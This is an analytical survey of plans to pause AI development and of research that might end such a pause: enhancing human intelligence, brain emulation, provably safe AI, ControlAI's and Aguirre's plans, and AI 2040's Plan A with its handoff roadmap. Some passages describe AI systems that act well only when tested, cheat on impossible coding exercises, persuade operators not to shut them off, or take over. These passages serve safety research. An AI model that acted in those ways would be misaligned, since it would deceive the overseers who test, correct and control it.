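*Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to insert favourable gene variants into adults' brain cells. It notes that for many traits, editing a fifth of the genes involved could move someone from the 3rd percentile to the 97th. But that estimate reflects the genes' effects over a whole life, including during brain development. In an adult, many of those genes are no longer active, and the brain has already formed most of its long-range connections.

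Delivery is a second obstacle. A cell-therapy lab manager who replied to the proposal thought that choosing and making the edits was relatively easy, but that getting the editing machinery into cells in a living body at any scale was hard. The machinery can also damage DNA, and it would never reach many brain cells. Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic limit for adults at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would be plenty, but he doubts that the effect would be large.

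Implants might also make people smarter by connecting distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. The August 2025 survey *Overview of some biotech based adult intelligence* covers which biological changes might make adults smarter, but not how to make those changes.

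The list of biological tasks is much more specific than anything pause advocates have said about alignment research. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), Benson-Tilsen asks for work on reading and editing epigenetic marks, sorting individual chromosomes, growing stem cells and detecting genuine gains in intelligence. A competent biologist would know how to begin on several of these, and almost none needs a large AI model, so a limit on training would hardly affect them. However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the charity behind the grant round, planned to give only $2 million to $4 million in 2026 for all kinds of human enhancement.

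### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a human brain and running a detailed simulation of it on a computer. An emulated researcher would not have to grow up and could think faster than a person if the hardware allowed it. Others could copy her or try small improvements on one copy at a time.

According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, scientists still lack detailed enough brain scans, the neuroscience to interpret them and possibly the computers to run an emulation. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring map also doesn't show how the cells behave. Benson-Tilsen notes that scientists partly understand what happens inside a neuron within a second but know little about processes that take longer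 than five seconds, and that the kind of thinking that matters here depends on these slower processes.

Forecasts vary widely. The philosopher Anders Sandberg's median estimate for the technology's arrival was 2064. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview cited a prediction market that gave it a 48% chance by 2039, but the same discussion includes a warning that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away. Two researchers who drafted a plan for a safety-minded AI company guessed, with "very low confidence", that it would take three to five years once fairly powerful AI systems could do most of the work. They assumed a huge effort that might cost trillions of dollars.

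That last estimate is of little use to MIRI, because it relies on AI systems that MIRI's halt would prevent anyone from building. Under MIRI's treaty, human neuroscientists would have to do the work at roughly their present speed, and the treaty might even restrict brain mapping.

Benson-Tilsen's warnings give a reason for such a restriction. A partly successful emulation project could produce a major advance in AI, and an emulation, unlike a brain, could keep growing. The emulation's values might also differ from the original person's, because the deep brain structures most involved in values are harder to model accurately than the cortex. Whoever owned the computer would have complete power over the emulated person. In his notes for the grant round, Benson-Tilsen writes that he would not want to support an emulation project unless someone first changed his mind about the danger. Emulation,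 the example Soares and Yudkowsky gave in 2024, now looks like the riskiest version of their plan.

### Power, children and faster AI research

Yudkowsky and Soares call it "entirely reasonable" to worry that a group of enhanced people might seize power. They think the risk is manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. The first safeguard works only if the people being enhanced are adults, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic. An institution could instead wait until the enhanced children had grown up and hire the most altruistic, but that would leave many equally intelligent people outside it.

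In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen argues that restricting enhancement to a small selected group would be largely infeasible and would rightly cause conflict. Parents already use embryo screening to avoid disease, and society has a strong interest in equal access to it. Wider access would make rule by an elite less likely, but it would also let more enhanced people do whatever research they liked, including AI research.

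In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen writes that he had always assumed more brainpower would be good for humanity, until several people asked him whether more geniuses would just build dangerous AI sooner. In the second essay he collects the arguments that they would, though he doesn't believe all of them. He distinguishes large training runs that use proven ideas from speculative research that needs only ordinary computers. Speculative research is limited mainly by the need for hard ideas, so smarter people would speed it up most. It also appeals to people who like technical puzzles, and governments find it hardest to detect. Smarter people would help regulation less, because it mostly takes patient explanation and negotiation, and most of the people who do that are already alive and would remain unenhanced.

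This is a serious problem for MIRI's halt, because the researchers it is meant to produce could bring it to an early end. Inspectors could count chips, but a generation of unusually gifted people might find ways to build a dangerous system with only a few legal ones. A more hopeful argument, made to MIRI's allies in biotechnology, is that smarter people would also design better treaties and institutions, and that rapid medical progress by human scientists would leave less reason to hurry towards superintelligence. Nobody has a good way to estimate which effect would be larger. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement probably reduces the risk, but admits doubt.

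Germline methods raise the question of consent. Benson-Tilsen replies that the same methods could also make a child exceptionally healthy and sane. No child consents to her genes, but these children would be born partly to do a particular job, and many would not want it. If one in fifty chose alignment research, a field of 1,000 researchers would need 50,000 children. At $100,000 each, the laboratory work would cost $5 billion, which governments could afford. The pressure these children might feel would be much harder to justify than the expense.

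Selection can also change traits that parents did not mean to change. For example, choosing embryos by a score for education raises the risk of bipolar disorder from about 1% to 1.16%. In *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, by contrast, children with higher scores for intelligence had fewer symptoms of ADHD and psychosis and no more autistic traits. But those were ordinary children, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of changes several times larger than any that occur naturally.

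The benefits would also be unequal, because geneticists have built most scores from the DNA of people with European ancestry. The 2026 score was 66% as strong among African Americans, and 59% as strong among East Asian Americans, as it was among people with European ancestry. This inequality would be a political problem for a halt that China has to help enforce. The proposal would also remind many people of twentieth-century eugenic programmes, in which governments sterilised people they considered unfit.

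Yudkowsky and Soares answer that these issues must be weighed against the deaths of everyone on Earth, if no other solution looks similarly promising. That reply is strong for someone who shares their view of the danger, but weaker for someone who thinks today's researchers could solve alignment during a thirty-year freeze, because they see an alternative that harms nobody.

### Who would check the enhanced researchers' work?

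Suppose everything goes well and the enhanced researchers announce a solution to alignment in 2070. If ordinary institutions cannot tell real alignment research from bogus research, they cannot check this solution. They would have to trust the researchers' judgement, much as they would have to trust an AI that offered a solution, though with better reason to believe that the researchers meant well.

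Yudkowsky and Soares hope for people who succeed whenever they expect to succeed. Outsiders could at least test this on other problems, without following the researchers' reasoning. The researchers could register confident predictions about difficult problems in physics, biology and engineering, and experiments would later show whether they were right. By the formula p ≈ 3/n from the discussion of the 2023 letter, 300 correct predictions in a row would show with 95% confidence that they were wrong less than 1% of the time. However, superintelligence might not resemble those problems closely enough for the result to apply.

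The same method could test the second premise now. One team could prepare twenty proposals for removing a fault from a small model, half of which work and half of which only appear to, and ask alignment researchers to tell them apart. It would support Yudkowsky's claim if experienced researchers did no better than chance, and weaken the case for waiting for smarter people if they did well, at least for problems of that size.

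Yudkowsky and Soares say only that the enhanced researchers should work out how to build a superintelligence instead of growing one. By "growing" they mean today's method of training. Building one would require a theory of intelligence good enough for engineers to understand each part of the system before they switched it on. Yudkowsky and Soares leave the search for that theory to the enhanced researchers, most of whom have not been born yet if Benson-Tilsen is right about the best method of enhancement.

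## Proposals to build AI that can be proved safe

Some supporters of a freeze think ordinary researchers can start now on the theoretical work that Yudkowsky and Soares would leave to researchers with enhanced intelligence. The AI Futures Project hopes its proposed slowdown will end with AI systems that people understand mathematically. These supporters would use the time to replace today's training methods, or at least to establish mathematical guarantees about the systems they produce.

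These proposals start from the limits of testing, which already made it hard to meet the 2023 letter's standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that very high confidence in a computer system requires a thorough understanding of its internal design as well as tests, but nobody understands a frontier model that well.

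### ControlAI's twenty-year moratorium

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, aims to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. It has three phases:

- In Phase 0, "Safety", countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions to prevent the development of AI that people cannot control.
- In Phase 1, "Stability", international institutions keep those rules from collapsing under rivalry between states or because of rogue developers.
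- In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists lay the foundations for powerful AI under human control. These include a "science and metrology of intelligence" and engineering methods that make AI safe by design.

ControlAI wants a metrology, or science of measurement, of intelligence. The group's Andrea Miotti explained why in an interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. If people knew how much intelligence makes a system a superintelligence, they could set a limit safely below that level and use any system under the limit. Nobody can currently identify that level. Miotti also wants a theory that would let developers predict what a system will and will not be able to do, and how badly it could fail.

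He would start with crude measurements, as people did with temperature when they put one hand in cold water and the other in hot. For AI, he suggests giving systems the same tasks as remote workers and recording exactly where they fail. Under ControlAI's licensing scheme, a system that outperformed remote workers would be treated as over the limit on computing power, even if its developers had stayed under it.

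Researchers could make the measurements without a freeze. For example, they could give the same few hundred jobs to freelancers and to AI systems, and ask clients to rate the work without knowing who did it. The theory is much vaguer, and it may never provide a single scale for comparing AI systems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is superhuman at its task but cannot answer an email, so its position on a general scale of intelligence would be a poor guide to its dangers.

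Miotti's interviewer doubted that theory usually comes first, since people built steam engines, saw what went wrong and improved them long before they had a good theory of heat. Miotti replied that people can learn from one exploding factory but might get no second attempt with superintelligence. The history of bridges gives both views some support. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. But engineers presumably developed that theory partly by studying the bridges that fell.

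ControlAI also proposes an international laboratory, called GUARD, for this research. GUARD would do work that is too risky for private companies, under the kind of security that governments use for military secrets, and would share the results with member countries once it had proved them safe. MIRI mentions a joint project only as one possibility, so ControlAI is more specific about who would employ the researchers, though it is less specific about what they would work on first.

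In July 2026, the AI Futures Project noted that nobody had written a scenario for a rival plan in as much detail as the one for its own. A reader suggested *A Narrow Path* as a good candidate for such a scenario.

### Aguirre's case for tool AI

Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, would stop only some kinds of development. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he revised in March 2025, wants to "close the gates" to superintelligence and to fully general AI that could replace people, but to keep building AI tools. He sees the greatest danger where three properties meet:

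- autonomy, the ability to carry out tasks with many steps without much human oversight
- generality, a wide range of uses, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained the system
- intelligence, which he defines as matching human experts at the tasks the system does best

Aguirre thinks people can get almost everything they want from AI systems that lack at least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. Biologists and doctors would use such tools to speed up medical progress, for example, though he concedes that cures would take longer than with more powerful AI.

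His example of how to close the gates, in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, starts with an American pause on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. That is a thousand times MIRI's limit and about twice the compute used to train Grok 4, so the newest models may already have reached it. He would also limit running systems to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do. An international agency could later raise the training limit if that seemed safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees".

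A system below these caps that is strong in all three properties would need a safety case guaranteeing that its risk of major harm is limited. The AI agents of late 2026 probably fall into this category, since they work for hours without supervision in many fields. Aguirre's rules might therefore force companies to withdraw existing products until researchers can provide the guarantees.

Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He wants the US government to fund an "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI. The project would pay for large programmes to prove that systems have particular features, such as an off-switch, and to rewrite existing software so that it is provably secure. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he admits that such proofs currently work only for quite short programs and simple properties, but he expects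 AI to extend them. He answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether people can manage even tool AI.

Aguirre would also support *A Narrow Path*, but in *Keep the Future Human* he says it would take even more political will than his own plan.

### Who among the scientists backs a freeze?

The technical side of these proposals comes mostly from two papers, neither of which calls for a freeze. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) came out in September, when the six-month pause that Tegmark's institute had called for would have been ending. It does say that provable controls on AI chips could limit how fast frontier AI advances.

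*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has 17 authors, including Tegmark, Bengio and Russell, who have all supported the Future of Life Institute's campaigns. Some of the others are academic specialists in logic and verification, and sharing a research interest with Tegmark does not show that they support a freeze. The paper recommends a mixture of methods that researchers can use at any time, starting with tests that need few resources and adding stronger guarantees as they become available.

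### A guarantee that a machine can check

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a stated requirement. A very small program shows what such a proof involves. It takes two whole numbers, a and b, and puts them in order:

if a ≤ b, return (a, b); otherwise return (b, a).

The requirement, or specification, is that the first number in the output is never larger than the second. The proof has two cases:

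1. If a ≤ b, the program returns (a, b), and a ≤ b is what the specification requires.
2. If not, then b < a. The program returns (b, a), and b < a implies b ≤ a.

A proof checker is a program that confirms that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. Once it accepts a proof about a program, the guarantee covers all possible inputs. If the program takes two 64-bit numbers, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

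Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line checker for Metamath, a formal system that covers most of mathematics. Anyone who trusts that code and the computer running it doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let an AI with unknown motives write the program and the proof, but not the checker.

The example's specification is incomplete, because a program that ignores its input and always returns (0, 0) meets it. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same two numbers as the input. No proof checker would catch this omission, because it only compares the program with the specification it receives.

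Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discover a useful algorithm, write a specification, write code that meets the specification, and prove that it does. They would have humans write the specification, with AI helping to find gaps. In 2023 they considered writing the code and proving it correct the hardest steps.

The first step uses neural networks, which are very good at learning. Tegmark and Omohundro expect them to be too messy to verify, so another AI would read the trained network and rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code. They suggest a small test of this idea. One team uses a known sorting program to generate examples and trains a network on them. A second team gets only the network and must recover a sorting algorithm from it. The task has a clear end point and needs very little computing power.

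Doing the same for a language model is harder. By 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI could not turn all its own knowledge into code until it reached human level, which may be too late. They hope that a separate AI with full access to the network could do this sooner.

### When the property is "does not harm people"

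Dalrymple and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty because they do not need to understand the network. It can remain a black box as long as something checks what it proposes to do. Their design has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took a given action
- a safety specification, which says which of those outcomes are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure

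The sorting program needed no world model because its specification concerned only inputs and outputs. Proving that an AI is harmless requires one because harm happens outside the computer. For example, someone could prove that an AI controlling a drug pump never gives more than 10 milligrams an hour. To prove that it never harms a patient, they would also have to model kidneys, allergies, other drugs, and nurses who type in the wrong weight.

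The table arranges some properties by how much a proof would have to cover. Most are examples from Dalrymple and colleagues or from Tegmark and Omohundro.

| Property | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| A program sorts numbers | One or two lines of logic | None |
| A DNA synthesiser refuses to make listed pathogens | The list | Very little biology |
| Nobody can log in without valid credentials | Short and precise | What an attacker could do to the software and the chip |
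| A self-driving car is safe in stated scenarios | Ranked rules for driving | Roads, weather, sensors and other drivers |
| A DNA synthesiser refuses anything that could become a pathogen | A limit on the risk of harm | How molecules cause disease |
| An AI stabilises the climate without damaging ecosystems | Definitions of a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem | The climate and everything that lives in it |
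| An AI assistant never harms people | Nobody has a complete one | People, institutions and the economy |

The two rows about DNA concern the same machine. A programmer can write the specification for the first in an afternoon, but proof for the second depends on facts about human cells that biologists can discover only by experiment.

A precise specification can still fail to prevent what it was written to prevent. A thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the login system would work exactly as proved and still let the thief read the files. "Harm" is much harder to specify, because people disagree about what it covers. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the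 chatbot believes is harmful, but researchers would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

Using something measurable as a substitute is also unsafe. If a hospital's AI had to keep complaints below a certain number, it could meet the target by making complaints harder to file. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target, and conclude that a specification for a capable AI may have to be very accurate.

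"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 0 is no specification, level 3 covers limited properties that people can write by hand, and level 7 would describe everything humans might want in every situation. The paper ranks world models from 0 to 5. At level 1, developers rely on a simulator that they trained but do not understand, while at level 3 human experts have checked the whole model. The scales can measure a project's progress, but nobody has turned them into a condition for ending a pause. An advocate could do so by naming the minimum level required for a given kind of AI.

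### Objections and replies

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that provably safe human-level AI was feasible. In remarks quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he warned that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories, and that a system simple enough for a proof would probably need an impossible amount of computing power. On the point about physics, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that present theories are accurate enough for the conditions in which computers operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

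A more serious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. They offer three replies. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety over n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This formula is helpful, but it also shows how demanding the task is. An AI that makes one decision a minute takes 525,600 steps in a year. To be 99% sure of a safe year, its designers would need a model that is wrong no more than about once in 50 million steps. Such accuracy might be possible for a lift or a chip, but no economist can predict people's behaviour anywhere near that well.

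Their second reply is that a dangerous AI would itself have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so accurate models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because an AI could escape with one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do.

The third reply is the best. Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. Someone who prefers ordinary testing has no good answer to that, but a supporter of an indefinite halt could agree and conclude that nobody should build a system whose effects nobody can model.

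People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviour and proving that the AI is safe for all of it, instead of predicting what a person will do. The range is difficult to choose, because hardly any useful answer could be proved safe against everything people might conceivably do with it, and the proof does not cover any behaviour left out.

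Hardware can also undermine a proof. In an attack called Rowhammer, someone reads certain memory cells repeatedly until neighbouring bits flip, which can break a guarantee about software even if the proof has no errors. Omohundro cites this attack as a reason to extend verification to hardware, including chips that provably do what their designers intended. He and Tegmark also want devices that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering, though they admit that an attacker could then disable the devices by tampering.

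Tegmark and Omohundro's strongest claim is that proof is the only path to controllable AI. They argue that because a computer has a finite number of states, if no proof of safety exists, some way to violate safety must exist, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. They are right that a violation must exist in that case, but it does not follow that an AI could find it. Every encrypted message has a key that would open it, yet an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing a random 256-bit key. A safety flaw may be just as hard to find, and so may a proof of safety.

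### Proofs are getting cheaper

The steps that Tegmark and Omohundro considered hardest have become much easier. Finding a proof means searching through strings of symbols. If each additional symbol doubled the number of candidates, there would be about a trillion candidates for a proof of 40 symbols, but only about two million in total for two separate proofs of 20 symbols. An AI that can break a problem into parts therefore has far fewer candidates to search. Tegmark and Omohundro report that a system from OpenAI proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020, and that one from Meta reached 82.6% in 2022. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with machine-checked proofs, and by late 2026 AI systems were writing such proofs for open research problems.

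Software is harder, partly because there is so much of it. The best-known verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its fewer than 10,000 lines of code took about twenty person-years. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists without human help, a job that would have taken a person between 2 and 17 weeks. Proving that much code correct at seL4's pace would take over thirty person-years. Unless AI also does the proving, the share of software that has been verified will shrink.

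Safeguarded AI is probably the best available evidence of how this research fares without a freeze. Nora Ammann directs the £59 million programme for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) still planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs and demonstrate a "gatekeeper", an AI that would identify and limit the risks of other AI agents. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, had hoped to show that this was a practical alternative to releasing powerful models as general chatbots.

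By May 2026, ARIA had changed its plans for two reasons, according to Ammann. Frontier AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Because of the faster progress, ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning specialised models to open-source tools with which any AI agent can write and check proofs. ARIA also cancelled a planned round of projects on applications such as energy grids, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Events had disproved its hypothesis that the riskiest AI might not become openly available.

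The money now goes mainly to proof tools and cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware that people already use, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. Researchers on an earlier project on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before building their mathematical models, which gives some idea of how much human work a world model takes even for one industry.

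Cheaper proofs make specifications more important. Ammann writes that as verification expands, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must still check. ARIA funds tools that search for hidden assumptions and awkward cases. It also funds research on how people with different interests could agree on acceptable risks. One form of specification it wants to support compares an action with doing nothing:

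P(harm if the system acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + δ,

where δ is the extra risk that people are willing to accept. A committee could choose δ fairly quickly. It would still have to define harm, and someone would have to estimate both probabilities.

### What a freeze would add

Most of the narrow tasks need no freeze. Researchers are already proving software secure, and they can build tamper-resistant chips, measure AI systems against remote workers, and try to extract algorithms from small networks while development continues. Dalrymple and colleagues note that partial successes like these would be useful even if the more ambitious goals prove impossible. A strict freeze might slow some of this work. Under MIRI's treaty, for example, training a new proof-writing model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would need an exemption, although researchers could keep using existing models.

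A freeze would matter more for gatekeepers, which are useful only if they are ready before the systems they are supposed to guard and developers agree to use them. ARIA gave up on its gatekeeper plan because AI advanced too quickly and agreement looked too far off. A freeze would also matter more for chips that run only proven code. Tegmark and Omohundro want every manufacturer of powerful hardware to adopt them, but a developer could avoid the requirement for years by using chips already in data centres.

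More time would also help with work that AI cannot easily speed up, such as experiments on how molecules cause disease and public debate about which risks are acceptable. The benefit for specifications is less clear, because Dalrymple and colleagues expect more capable AI to make good specifications easier to write, by proposing them and finding cases where two versions differ. If they are right, a freeze would give people more years to work on specifications but delay the more capable AI that would help them.

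None of these authors estimates how long it would take to specify harm for a general AI system, and ControlAI does not derive its 20 years from such an estimate. The missing estimate matters most for Aguirre, because he mentions that governments might raise his limit on training once there are provable guarantees. He could make this condition easier to meet by asking for different proofs at each stage. Before a first, small increase, developers might have to prove that an operator can always cut a model's access to its computers. They could write that specification today, though it would not cover a model that persuades the operator not to cut its access.

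## AI 2040: Plan A and the use of AI systems as alignment researchers

Human researchers might need decades to define harm precisely or to prove anything important about a large neural network. The AI Futures Project proposes that AI systems do most of this work during a ten-year slowdown. Its Plan A, by Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors, is a year-by-year story that runs to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend this course but do not predict it. They give something like it a 5% to 20% chance, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo.

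Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of *AI 2040: Plan A*, explains its deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China move nearly all AI chips to data centres that both can inspect. Training stops worldwide, then resumes in January 2030. The two governments then raise a shared limit on AI capability as fast as they think is safe. Companies must publish how they train their models, but not the weights. By the mid-2030s the best systems match the top human experts. The governments hold them at that level for about five years, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

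### The research, stage by stage

Safety in the early years depends on containing the AI systems and monitoring what they do, because nobody can yet be sure they are honest.

Developers then do what Kokotajlo calls ordinary science. They change how they train a model, see how its behaviour changes, and try again. One concrete task is to find programming exercises that are impossible to solve honestly, so that a model can earn its reward only by cheating. Companies probably use some of these in training. They already look for them, but don't make it a priority to find them all while they are racing each other. In a slowdown they could, and an outsider could check the result. By the 3/n rule from the discussion of the 2023 letter, an inspector who examined 3,000 randomly chosen exercises and found no impossible ones could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% were impossible.

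Developers could also accept designs that are less efficient but easier to understand. Today's models do much of their reasoning in words. In Kokotajlo's example, a model that reasoned in raw numbers instead might be five times more efficient, but people could not read its reasoning.

He thinks a couple of years of this, with huge investment, could produce expert-level AIs that are honest as far as anyone can tell. Researchers would have a textbook account of how training gave a model its concept of honesty and made it act on that concept. He calls such AIs "non-robustly" aligned because they might still behave badly in an untested situation or make a mistake when designing their successors.

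These AIs then become the alignment researchers. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, and finds it plausible that they would solve alignment in a few years. He thinks human researchers alone probably wouldn't solve it in a decade.

How much time the AIs save depends on what they cannot speed up. Suppose a share h of the work has to happen at human speed, because people must read the results or wait for long experiments. If AIs do the rest s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

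1 / [h + (1 − h)/s].

If checking by people makes up 10% of the work and AIs do the rest 100 times faster, the whole project goes about nine times faster, and fifty years of human work takes five and a half years. If checking makes up 30%, the same work takes fifteen years, and even faster AIs would barely help. Plan A allows about five years at the expert level, so it can succeed on time only if checking by people is a fairly small part of the work.

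In the last stage, the AIs would look for a robust solution, such as a new kind of system that is transparent by design, or a proof that an AI will always behave as intended. Meanwhile, people would debate which values the AIs should have, and whether the AIs should obey governments or follow the general will of humanity. This stage is the vaguest because Kokotajlo leaves the theory to the AIs. He admits that a robust solution may not exist.

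### Handoff

At handoff, people let AI systems take over the work of making later AI systems safe. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* defines full handoff as AIs doing virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside dangers and making the strategic decisions. In Plan A this happens around 2040. Alexander explains that aligned AIs would also get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that nobody could launch them in a coup, while human leaders went on making everyday policy.

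Kokotajlo describes a "chain of trust", in which each generation of AIs designs a better one. If each generation had a 99% chance of building an aligned successor, the chance of twenty successes in a row would be

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

But if each generation were also better at the job and halved the risk of a mistake, the total risk would stay below 2% however many generations followed. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the plan and the chief scientist at Redwood Research, describes AIs that would make their successors steadily more aligned, wise and competent as being in a "basin of good deference". Before handoff, researchers would have to show that their AIs were in this basin, but the tests for that do not exist yet.

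"AI 2040: Plan A" does not require a handoff to AIs by 2040. If alignment remains unsolved, the governments can keep AI at the expert level indefinitely. Alexander adds that even after the handoff, the AIs should wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if they need that long to be sure it is safe. This flexibility is an advantage over a freeze with a fixed end date, provided someone can tell whether alignment is solved.

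### Why the authors think a freeze can be too long

They worry most that the deal will collapse. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI treaty collapsed after fifty years with little progress, the race would restart from roughly the same place, possibly in a worse political climate.

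Eli Lifland, another co-author, estimates a 35% to 40% chance that the deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years. At that rate, the deal would have only about a 40% chance of lasting ten years intact. This is a good argument against a fifty-year halt, but it is also a problem for Plan A, which needs the deal for a decade. Lifland answers that better AIs would probably help stabilise the deal, and that if it failed anyway, researchers would at least have used those AIs to make progress on alignment.

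Hidden chips are another reason. "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and calculates that a government secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. Better chips and algorithms would also erode the limits, which MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to prevent. A world without advanced AI would also stay exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

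All these reasons concern how long a freeze can safely last, and none depends on how long alignment research will take. "AI 2040: Plan A" expresses the hope that the research will fit into the time available.

### The alignment roadmap

One of the supplements, an alignment roadmap by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, is the most detailed research plan in these proposals. They call it "a very rough draft" and compare it to internal research notes. They wrote it for a different situation from the one in Plan A.

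The "A" in Plan A comes from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which ranks plans by how much political will they require, with Plan A requiring the most. The roadmap is for Plan C, in which there is no treaty, and a single responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months and is willing to spend most of that lead on safety. Greenblatt and Larsen think the most likely result of Plan C is arguably that misaligned AIs take over.

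| Phase | When it begins | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | Develop tests and methods while AIs are too weak to be a major danger |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AIs make labour in AI research three times as productive | Keep the AIs under control and get useful safety work out of them |
| Pause | AIs are capable enough to take over the research, if they are also aligned | Make them trustworthy enough for handoff |
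| After handoff | Humans hand over | The AIs manage the development of their successors |

The company pauses late because each month of a pause is more useful when better AIs can help. If it waited too long, the AIs would become too dangerous to control, so "AI 2040: Plan A" places the pause at the lowest level of ability at which handoff could work.

The hardest research task is dealing with models that behave well only because they detect that someone is testing them. Researchers can't rely on ordinary tests for this, so Greenblatt and Larsen would have them study stand-ins for these models. They expect about half the value to come from models that became deceptive through training without anyone directly teaching them to be. A third would come from looser analogies, such as a model that expresses conservative opinions only when it is confident that the user is conservative. Only a sixth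 would come from models that researchers had trained to imitate deception. Greenblatt and Larsen value this last kind least, which includes the blind test with planted flaws described at the start of this report, because the results may not carry over to real cases.

Once researchers can rule out deception, the remaining work is more like normal engineering. They train the AIs on some behavioural tests and hold back others to check whether the improvement carries over to tasks the AIs have not practised.

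The AIs would also have to be good at research that is hard to check. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest several ways to measure this:

- Give a model only limited training material, and see whether it rediscovers ideas that people found later.
- Ask it to reproduce alignment research that an institute has finished but not published.
- Give it only what people knew in 2005, and judge its ideas about AI strategy in hindsight.
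- Have it design a rocket without testing any parts, then build the rocket and see if it flies.

These tasks have methods, and outsiders could verify most of the results. But it isn't clear that someone who can design a rocket without testing it can also judge an argument about superintelligence. Greenblatt and Larsen hope that some general reasoning skills carry over.

Greenblatt expects AIs to speed up safety research less than AI research in general, because it is harder to check. One of his estimates uses the formula

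safety speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6.

When AIs make AI research labour 15 times as productive, safety research goes about 5 times as fast. At that rate, a six-month pause is worth two and a half years of ordinary work. Plan A's five years at the expert level would be worth 25 years, and probably more, since the AIs would be better by then.

A decade would let researchers do different work as well as more of it. Under Plan A, they could start again with a different design, whereas a company with a few months has to patch the models it already has. The roadmap considers cutting back on containment early to save resources. It has a section on how the strategy would change under other plans, but its phases and priorities are designed for a company with little time.

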